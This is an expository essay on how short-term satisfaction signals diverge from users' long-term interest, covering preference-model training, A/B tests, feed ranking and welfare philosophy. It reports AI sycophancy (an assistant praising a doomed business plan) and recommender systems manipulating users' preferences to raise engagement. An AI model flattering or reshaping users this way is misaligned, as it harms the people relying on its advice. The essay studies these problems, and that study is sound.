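# Short-term user satisfaction and long-term user interest: whether they diverge and how hard it is to tell

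## Satisfaction signals, preferences and interests

Companies that run online platforms and AI assistants adjust them based on satisfaction signals. These are signs that someone liked or used the product, such as a click, a thumbs-up, a chosen answer or a return visit, which a company can record within seconds or days. A user's long-term interest is what is good for that person over months or years. The two often agree, since someone who gets a correct answer quickly is both pleased and better off. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked when they diverge, and whether companies could detect this from the data they collect.

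Suppose a woman shows an AI assistant her plan for a café. The plan is weak because the rent would take most of the income she could hope for, but the assistant tells her it is exciting and well thought out. She is pleased, clicks thumbs-up and comes back the next day to work on the menu. A year later the café has closed and her savings are gone. Researchers call the assistant's behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of this fault.

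The story contains four separate things. The first is the signal, here the thumbs-up and the return visit, which the company can count. The second is the satisfaction she felt when she read the praise, which only she had access to. The third is her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after thinking it over with the relevant information. Had she understood the figures for the rent, she would almost certainly have wanted a warning. The fourth is her long-term interest. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's good consists in pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or things such as health and friendship, but on nearly any view losing one's savings is bad for a person.

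### Three gaps

The signal can differ from the user's satisfaction, satisfaction from reflective preference, and reflective preference from long-term interest. In the café story, only satisfaction and reflective preference differ, because she enjoyed something she would not have wanted had she known more. Her click accurately recorded her pleasure, and the warning she would have wanted on reflection would also have served her long-term interest.

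A user can also be satisfied without the company recording any signal of it. Suppose instead that the assistant warns her about the rent, and she is grateful, drops the plan and closes the window without clicking anything. She has good reason to be satisfied and is better off, but the company has no sign of her satisfaction. It could also mistake annoyance for satisfaction. If the assistant keeps making mistakes in her spreadsheet and she has to come back six times to correct them, the count of return visits rises as she gets more annoyed.

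A gap between reflective preference and interest is harder to illustrate without taking sides, because anyone who holds that a person's good simply is whatever she would want on reflection will deny that the two can differ. Say she studies the figures, waits a month, talks to an accountant, and still wants to open the café and still wants encouragement. The assistant encourages her, and she enjoys it and clicks. She then loses her savings and is miserable for years. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes from David Hume the general point that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including goals that harm the person who has them.

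Each gap needs a different remedy. If a company learned to measure pleasure perfectly, it would close the gap between signal and satisfaction, but the café owner would be no better off.

### What people do, say and would want

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what a person does. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that most platforms rely on this inference, and they illustrate the risk with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host cannot tell the two cases apart by watching the guest eat.

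Gabriel lists several reasons why people choose things that harm them: they may not know the consequences, they may be addicted, they may give the future far too little weight, or they may want to hurt themselves. The café owner acts out of ignorance, while the chip-eater's reason is closer to impatience. Inferring wants from behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different sets of wants would explain the same behaviour equally well. Choosing between them requires controversial assumptions about how rational people are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with its user.

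A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. In a survey, the café owner might well have said that she preferred frank criticism to praise. People answer such questions imperfectly, and may ask for frankness that they then dislike.

Reflective preferences are the hardest of the three to observe because they are what a person would want if better informed, and nobody can interview that hypothetical person. Some writing on platforms blurs the line between reflective preferences and interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines its subject as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". In the terms used here, that definition describes reflective preferences, although the word "value" in the title suggests interests. A platform could satisfy those preferences while some users came to harm.

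### The signals and who supplies them

| Signal | What it records | How soon it arrives | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, like, reply, share | An act on one item, without the reason for it | Seconds | Anyone active, but heavy users far more than others |
| Time spent | How long an item or a session held someone | Seconds to hours | Every user, without deciding to |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one answer | Seconds | The few who bother to click |
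| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers someone prefers | Seconds to minutes | Paid raters, or users whom the product asks |
| Return visit | A decision to use the product again | A day to a month | Every user, including those who stop coming |
| Survey | A reply to a question that the company wrote | Whenever the company asks | A sample, minus those who ignore it |

Clicks, replies, messages sent and time spent are called engagement, the behavioural kind of satisfaction signal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) treats return visits separately as "retention", because they reflect a choice about the whole product rather than a single item in it. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

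Engagement data is plentiful but hard to interpret. As Cunningham and colleagues note, someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Engagement may not even express liking. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), who were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

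Ratings are easier to interpret but come from very few people. In the logs that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined, users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns. People who do rate answers tend to approve. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a thumbs-up share for Anthropic's assistant Claude of 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with a warning that people who rate answers are a self-selected group. Typed remarks are more often negative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied people often just leave, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative remarks were frequent in later turns and positive ones rare. These figures come from different products, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who looked only at thumbs would think most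 users were happy, while typed remarks alone could easily suggest the opposite.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because the company can choose at random whom to ask. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about single items. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that a survey may represent users well and still reach only a small fraction of them. Controls such as "see less like this" let users say what they want more directly, but only a fraction of users adopt them.

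### How an A/B test works

Any of these signals becomes a proxy metric when a company uses it in place of something that is slower or impossible to measure. This happens most often in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to version A or version B of a product and compare the results.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant should sound warmer. It randomly assigns half its users to the current version and half to a warmer one. Because assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, wealth, mood and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the warmer tone caused the difference. Analysts compare thumbs-up rates and return visits, and if the warmer version does better, the company gives it to everyone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests that inform a launch typically run for one to two weeks.

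The café owner could be using the warmer version. Her thumbs-up and her return the next day count in its favour, and the test ends about fifty weeks before her savings run out. Companies can wait longer with a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version for months to detect slow effects. Platform teams commonly use holdouts to judge six to twelve months of work. Even a holdout would miss her loss unless the company asked about money, because random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only on the outcomes the company measures.

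Different measures use different units, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD). The SD describes how far people's scores typically fall from the average. If scores on a ten-point well-being scale have an SD of 2 points, a change that raises the average by 0.2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD.

### How a feed ranks items

Companies use A/B tests to choose which version of a product people get. They also use signals to choose what each person sees within it. X's feed is the best documented example. In 2023 the company, then still called Twitter, became the first major social platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

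When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the version of the code examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows and others from accounts they don't follow. A model then predicts how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage adds advertisements.

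The description of its code that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen predicted reactions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

X scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adding the results. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Under those weights, a post with a 20% chance of a like, 4% of a repost and 1% of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.135 = 0.275. A second post, with chances of 5%, 1% and 2%, scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.305 and ranks higher, although the user is four times less likely to like it. In August 2026 X published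 new weights that cut the reply to 5. If the other two weights stay at their old values, the scores become 0.19 and 0.135, and the order flips even though the predictions are the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding what it is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes.

Real systems are more complicated than the formula. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes the observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", since the full ranking usually includes estimates of whether an item is, for example, clickbait or low-quality news. Outsiders have difficulty establishing how much these estimates matter, even on X, where Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running code depends on models, lists or settings that the company did not release.

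### How a preference model trains an assistant

An assistant has no stock of finished posts to sort. It writes each answer afresh, so human approval has to enter earlier, in training. A common method starts by having the assistant write two answers to the same request. A person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a preference model, a second model whose job is to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives every answer a number, and the usual formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

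P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the assistant on new requests, using the preference model's score as the reward, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They normally add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

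This procedure can turn a mild human preference into a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose raters who see a weak business plan choose the flattering answer over the critical one 60% of the time. From these odds of 1.5 to 1, the preference model learns to score flattery about 0.4 higher. In the textbook version, training multiplies the odds that the assistant will flatter by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, and an assistant that initially flattered half the time would end up flattering about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and developers also use other rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. The raters whose preference is amplified had no savings in the business and chose in a minute or two.

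### Two questions

Can satisfaction signals and long-term interest diverge enough to matter in real products? If they did, could the developer detect it? Evidence on one question need not settle the other, because a large divergence could leave no trace in the data that a company keeps.

To count the café owner's loss as a harm, the developer would have to learn a year later that her savings were gone, which she has no particular reason to report. It would also have to know what would have happened if the assistant had warned her, since she might have opened the café anyway. Nobody can know this for a single person, but random assignment makes the comparison possible for large groups, provided that somebody measures the right outcome late enough.

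Researchers outside the companies can rarely change a product, but they can run deactivation experiments, in which they pay or require randomly chosen users to stop using it for a time and then compare them with users who continued. These experiments measure the effect of the product as a whole over that period, but they don't show which part of it was responsible.

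## What counts as a person's long-term interest

Anyone who measures whether a product serves its users' interests has to decide what to record, and philosophers and economists disagree about what that should be. The main candidates are what a person chooses at the time, what she endorses afterwards, what she would want if fully informed, how her life feels to her, and goods, such as health, that benefit her whether or not she wants them.

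Dan has watched short videos for four hours every evening for the past three years. He mildly enjoys them and has no regrets. In that time he has lost touch with most of his friends, and he sleeps about six hours a night. Ruth once stayed up an hour too late because a video site kept recommending clips about first aid, and she was tired the next day. Two years later she recognised the signs of a stroke in herself, got to hospital quickly and recovered. She had learned the signs from those clips but has forgotten that, so she still calls the hour wasted.

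### Choice at the time

Dan knows more about his evenings than any company does, and he lives with the consequences of how he spends them. For such reasons, a person's choices are usually treated as the guide to their interest. By this standard both users did well, since both chose to keep watching. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) go further in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, arguing that choices can guide an economist simply because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying goal.

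People's choices can change even when nothing they care about has changed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later, and more of them picked an unhealthy one when they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Neither experiment shows which price or snack was right.

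Bernheim and Rangel built a method for judging which options are better for a person whose choices conflict. They separate the options from the circumstances of choosing, such as the time of day or the default setting, and look at what the person picks across many circumstances. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes picks one and sometimes the other when both are available, the method doesn't rank them.

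Suppose someone plans in the morning to read that evening, but in the evening picks up her phone instead. One might trust the morning choice because she made it away from temptation, or the evening choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone cannot settle which one should count. Asking her doesn't help, because if she answers in advance, she is again choosing away from temptation.

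A method that never overrules anyone leaves many questions open, so Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst delete choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, which doesn't mean they want to be hit. The analyst might justify a deletion with a test of the person's knowledge or even a brain scan. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a general objection to deleting choices in this way. An economist who sets aside choices made under addiction, for example, needs a view of what is wrong with addiction, and that view has to come from outside the person's preferences.

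If Dan would also choose the videos when asked in the morning, they count as better for him unless someone shows that he misunderstands what he is choosing. Ruth's options can't be ranked this way, because she chose one at midnight and would have chosen another at breakfast.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with complete information, full attention, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists.

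The main example in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. The paper compares him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may not determine how much health a given pleasure is worth. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Economists could then correct all of Joe's errors and still not find a consistent preference.

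It is disputed how far this counts against Bernheim and Rangel. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, concedes that the part of their method that leaves conflicts unresolved needs no inner agent, and objects only to the deletions. He accepts deletion in an easy case, where a woman picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as holding bananas. His harder case comes from an experiment by Bernheim and two co-authors, who described the same investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. If someone misunderstood compound interest and gave two different valuations, they treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that both descriptions fit the same cash flow and neither is truer.

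That answer is less persuasive than the cafeteria argument, since a person who cannot turn a rate into a sum of money doesn't know what she would receive. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden and points to limits of Sugden's own approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends reconstructing preferences by arguing that rationality can be a matter of structure rather than of a reasoning process, so no inner agent has to do the reasoning. A company can therefore fairly discount a choice when the user lacked a fact, such as that a free trial would turn into a paid subscription, but it has much weaker grounds for doing so when the user knew the facts and weighed them differently.

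### Endorsement afterwards

Asking people after the event can give the wrong answer, although it seems sensible because they know more by then about how things turned out. Looking back, Dan endorses his evenings and Ruth regrets her hour, but Ruth is wrong because she never connected the hour with her recovery.

Whether someone regrets a choice also depends on when they are asked. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had suggested that if Joe deeply regrets eating cake, health must matter more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues replied to Hausman in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). They picture Joe in front of a mirror, not hungry, looking at his waistline and regretting the cake. But Joe might equally have regretted choosing fruit while he was in the cafeteria, if he had been unable to afford the cake. They see no reason to treat Joe at the mirror as the real Joe.

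Memory also distorts how people judge their own experiences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, report an experiment in which people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one. People seem to judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and to ignore how long it lasted. An app could exploit this by ending each session pleasantly, so that users would later describe the session more favorably even though the rest of it was no better.

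The problem gets worse when the product has changed the person who answers. The political theorist Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want less of what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Dan doesn't miss his friends, that may be because he has got used to living without them. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as having a child, that change what a person values in ways she could not have foreseen. A parent who is glad she had a child is judging by values she gained from having one, and if she had stayed childless, she might have been just as glad of that.

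An AI system can also have an incentive to cause such a change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a system showed him some. The first showing scores −100 because Bob does not yet like them, and each later one scores +100 because he now does. The total is zero after two showings and 100 after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead and maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions, each scored by his preferences at that moment, will show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained over long periods on clicks have an objective close to this one.

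Scoring the system by Bob's final opinion is worse still, because it rewards the system for converting him even if the system acts only once. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training assistants, in which people judge answers after reading them, and suggest that it may explain why assistants flatter users. Holding the system to Bob's original preferences avoids that incentive but causes other problems. For example, a therapy chatbot held to its user's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

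They compared eight such objectives and found faults in all of them. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person, before and after, would rate at least as highly as having no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. They also point out that if the videos were about opera and Bob came to love it, the numbers would be the same, but most people would think he had gained. Their examples are deliberately tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but don't measure how often real products change people in this way.

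### What a fully informed person would want

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person's good is what he would want if he were fully informed. Peter Railton later refined this to what the informed self would want the actual person to want. A fully informed Dan has no use for a map, but he would want the real Dan to carry one. On this view, reflective preference and long-term interest are the same thing. The view handles Ruth's case well, because she would be glad of the hour if she knew what it had done for her.

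Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be informed in the required way. *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The informed self must judge whole lives, and must not err.
2. Some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it, so she has to live each one.
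3. If she lives them in turn and remembers them all, the earlier lives change the later ones. Nobody can experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does after ten worldly ones.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers the memories at the end, her judgements at different stages may conflict, and nothing settles which of them counts.

Gwern argues against the first premise because a standard that allows no errors would also rule out judges of every other ethical question. Stephen Campbell, whose reply the essay describes, likewise accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa rejects the second premise, arguing that one can assess a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it.

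According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati's objections start from the premise that something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. To understand every possible life, an ideal adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack, so the adviser may care about things that the person does not. In that case, the adviser's advice does not determine what is good for the person. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds.

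Rosati's other objection is that the adviser could not exist. Some choices are about what sort of person to become, such as whether to be attentive or oblivious to other people's feelings. A person can fully appreciate either life only if she already has a certain character. To appreciate both, the adviser would have to change so completely that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this makes such an adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove that she is impossible. He adds that both objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept a version limited to what the person is capable of knowing.

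The weaker version is probably enough for Ruth, who is missing only one fact. Dan's case is harder. If he learned exactly what he had lost by spending his evenings on videos, he might be appalled, or he might not care. If he didn't care, this theory would imply that the videos were good for him.

An objection that the philosopher David Enoch raised in 2005 also applies to the weaker version. It makes sense to consult a better-informed Dan if he is better at detecting what is good for him, but it is less clear why his wishes should make something good for him. Similarly, people charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to care about the battery.

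### How life feels

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions from how pleasant or unpleasant it is to experience. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Because he never remembers the shock, he uses both equally often. An observer who watched only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

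They propose measuring how a person feels at each moment and adding up the results over time, with every moment counting equally:

total = ∫ v(feeling at time t) dt

Here v converts ratings into values we can add, with zero for a neutral moment. Suppose Dan watches videos for four hours, each with a value of 2, for a total of 8. If he went out instead, he might spend an hour travelling at −1 and three hours with friends at 5, for a total of 14. He could sincerely say that he enjoys his evenings and still be missing something better. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts have no regrets about their addiction because they remember the intense pleasure and neglect how long the mild misery lasted.

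They limit their claim to cases where someone has already judged that feelings are the relevant standard. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known reason to doubt that feelings always are. He imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank, and expected most people to refuse it. If they are right to refuse, something other than experience matters to how well a life goes.

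### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

Many philosophers take Nozick's machine to suggest that friendship, knowledge, health and achievement are good for people in themselves. By this standard, Dan has lost something and Ruth has gained from her hour. The approach is attractive here because it counts the loss of a friend as a harm even if using a product has led someone not to mind it.

The usual objection to defining a person's interest by an objective list of goods is Rosati's premise that something can be good for a person only if they could care about it. If someone could never care about friendship, it seems odd to insist that friendship would be good for them. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and people who agree that health belongs on it may disagree about religion or a successful career.

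The table applies each standard to the two users.

| Standard | Dan, who regrets nothing | Ruth, who regrets a useful hour |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at the time | Good for him | Good for her |
| Choice that never varies with circumstances | Good for him, if he would choose it in the morning too | No verdict |
| Endorsement afterwards | Good for him | Bad for her |
| What he or she would want if fully informed | Depends on how he would react to the facts | Good for her |
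| Experience added up over time | Depends on how other evenings would have felt | Good for her, because of the years after the stroke |
| Goods that do not depend on wanting them | Bad for him | Good for her |

A company that replaced watch time with a survey about regret would still count Dan as well served, and would now get Ruth wrong.

### Who may say that a contented user is mistaken?

Anyone who says Dan is mistaken needs a standard that Dan does not apply himself, and a defender of Dan can ask where that standard came from. If it came from the critic's own idea of a good life, Dan has no reason to accept it. If it came from what Dan would want with perfect information and self-control, the critic has to say what that is, and no one can check the answer.

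Sugden has developed this case furthest. In his view, even a person's sense of what matters in life shifts with the situation, so there may be no settled judgement for an expert to find. He considers it a kind of elitism to respect people's preferences only when they fit a theory of rational choice. He says most economists address an imagined planner who wants to make people better off, whereas he addresses the people themselves. A 30-year-old choosing a pension can see that a larger one is better without knowing what she will want at 80, or asking anyone to approve of it. By the same reasoning, users can ask a platform for more options and better controls without giving it authority over how they live. Users made much the same demand when they protested against OpenAI's removal of a chatbot they found warmer than its replacement.

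There are also practical reasons for caution. A company that claims to know its users' true interests is hardly impartial, and Ruth's case shows that even sincere attempts to protect people from regret can take away something that helped them.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, by contrast, argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and a feed has to put its posts in some order. Sunstein uses the term "libertarian paternalism" for steering people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. According to Sugden, Sunstein answers the charge that he assumes an inner rational agent by saying that many errors are so obvious and serious that correcting them need not wait for a definition of error. Sugden finds this answer frustrating, and it helps little in cases like Dan's, where the dispute is over whether there is an error. But Sugden's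 own proposal gives limited help with ordering a feed, because two orderings can offer the same posts and the same controls.

The objection to paternalism is much stronger against overruling Dan than against finding out how his evenings affect him. Infante and colleagues themselves treat how to measure welfare as a separate question from what governments should do with the results. A researcher could discover that such evenings lead people to lose friends, tell Dan, and leave the decision to him. His contentment also counts for less if the product caused it, though someone would have to show that it did.

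Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a partial way round the dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Accounting already works something like this. An accountant who produces false accounts has done the job badly, even if the client is delighted. An assistant that praised a hopeless business plan could likewise fail its standard, even if nobody had a theory of what is good for the business owner. However, the people negotiating the standards would need some idea of what helps and harms people, so they would still face the question of what counts as a person's interest.

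### Which of these can be measured

Choices are the easiest to record, and platforms already record them. Bernheim and Rangel's stricter test requires the same person's choices under different conditions, such as in advance and in the moment. An ordinary A/B test shows each user only one version, so it can reveal that circumstances change what a group chooses, but not which individuals would reverse their choice.

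Companies can survey users months later to ask whether they endorse their use of a product. The answers are hard to interpret because the product may have changed the standards users judge it by.

Nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want. Researchers can get partial evidence by giving randomly chosen users some relevant information, such as how much they sleep on nights when they watch videos, and checking whether they change their habits. This only tests the effect of one fact on people who still don't know most of the other relevant facts.

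Researchers can measure feelings by asking people at intervals to record how they feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider another technique, the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode. *Back to Kahneman* adds two demanding conditions: the ratings must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the episode must be independent of any others it might be combined with. An evening of videos that spoils the next morning fails the second condition, unless the researchers also count the morning.

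A cheaper method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) lists such evaluations as one of three measurable components of subjective well-being, alongside feelings and a sense of purpose. People's answers depend partly on what they are thinking about at the time, so asking about phones first may change the result.

Many things that are good for people whether or not they want them are easy to measure separately. Researchers can record sleep, savings, exam results and hours spent with friends, and a randomised trial can show how a product affects each. Combining them into an overall measure is harder. If a trial found that an app made its users sleep twenty minutes less a night and feel slightly less lonely, more data on sleep and loneliness would not settle whether they were better off.

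## Models in which the signal rises and the user is worse off

Nobody can observe a real user's long-term interest directly, but a modeler can define it by assumption. The modeler then imagines a company that sees only the signal and raises it as high as possible, and works out what happens to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of chips, built such a model. Their company wants only to make its users happy, so greed cannot explain anything that goes wrong.

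### A viewer who stays too long

Tom opens a video app. While he is interested, each video is worth v to him on average, but he gives up W, the value of whatever else he would have done with that time, so he gains v − W per video. After each video, he is still interested with probability q. Once his interest is gone, further videos are worth nothing to him, and he loses W on each one.

If Tom always acted on reflection, he would leave at that point. But each video also has a probability p of hooking him, in which case he goes straight to the next one without asking himself whether he wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". In their terms, Tom has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and they count only the reflective self's gains and losses as his welfare.

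He watches the first video for certain, a second with his interest intact with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), which is the average number of videos he watches while interested. After that he watches at least one more with probability p, at least two more with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p). Altogether:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

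He gains v − W on each video he watches while interested and loses W on each one he watches afterwards:

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Before opening the app Tom estimates his expected welfare, and if it is negative he stays away. He doesn't need to know p or q for this, only how his visits tend to turn out. Here are the results when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
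|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0, because Tom has quit | 0 |

Suppose the company keeps making its videos more moreish and tracks session length. Sessions double from 10 videos to 20, which looks like growing enthusiasm, and then Tom deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they noted that people who publicly quit a platform "cold turkey" are often its heaviest users.

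The ending does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as Tom's welfare is above zero, the company can raise p a little further and get a longer session without losing him. So the longest session it can get is the one that leaves him with nothing. In general this happens at

p = 1 − W / ((v − W)/(1 − q) + W)

which gives 10/11 here. The result assumes that moreishness is the only thing the company can change.

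If the company instead improves the videos, keeping p at 0 and raising q to 0.95, Tom's interest lasts twice as long. Sessions again average 20 videos, but his welfare is now 20. An A/B test that measured only session length could not distinguish this outcome, the best in the example, from the worst one in which Tom doesn't quit.

The average and spread of session lengths are not always enough to tell the good case from the bad one. They are enough for this pair, since the SD is about 19 videos in the good case and 14 in the bad one. But p/(1 − p) equals 1/(1 − p) − 1, so p and q affect session length in exactly the same way, and swapping their values leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. If v is 3, a feed with q at 0.9 and p at 0.8 gives sessions averaging 14 videos and welfare of 16. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.9, the average and spread are the same, but welfare is 1.

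### When longer sessions are good news

Content that hooks people often pleases them too, so Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Suppose v is 2 + p, with q still at 0.9 and W at 1. As p rises from 0, Tom's welfare climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions average 12 videos. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.95 and sessions average more than 29. If a company kept raising p to lengthen sessions, Tom's welfare would start to fall after the peak even though his sessions kept getting longer.

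Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. Their example of the second case, which does not involve impulse, is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If p is 0, a course of 10 videos worth 2 each gives Tom a welfare of 10, while a padded course of 20 videos worth 1.4 each gives him 8. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a similar example of a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may gain from a long conversation, but an engineer who wants a quick answer does not.

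They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best they could have. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every video is worth within 0.05 of 2, and sessions on the best possible feed average 10 videos. By their formula, Tom then loses at most about 1.2 units of welfare, out of roughly 10, if the platform chooses the feed with the longest sessions. If p can go as high as 0.9, the same formula puts the limit at more than 19 units, which is too high to be a guarantee.

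The company needs information from outside the session to know which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how they feel about the time they just spent and comparing the answers with session length. With Tom's original values, the comparison would be very informative. When p is 0, each extra video adds 1 to his welfare, so he should report that longer sessions were better. When p is 0.9, his average welfare is 1 whatever the session's length.

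Design changes such as break reminders can also help. A reminder makes little difference to someone who is still interested, but it gives a hooked viewer a chance to stop. If many people leave right after a reminder, the content is probably moreish. The company could also check whether people come back less often.

### Choosing items by their appeal

Companies influence session length, and they also decide which item to show or which answer to reward. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two qualities: enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. In their model, people choose according to a weighted sum of the two. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later, but finally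 saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

A stripped-down version of this idea shows when picking the top-scoring items does harm:

signal = interest + surface appeal

Interest here means how well an item serves the user in the long run. Surface appeal is everything else that wins clicks or approval, such as a striking thumbnail or a flattering tone. Both scores are relative to the average item. The model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for interest and 2 for surface appeal, so items differ more in appeal than in interest.

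Suppose first that the two are independent, so that knowing an item's appeal tells you nothing about its interest. For bell-shaped distributions, the average interest of items with a given signal is

(covariance of interest and signal ÷ variance of signal) × signal

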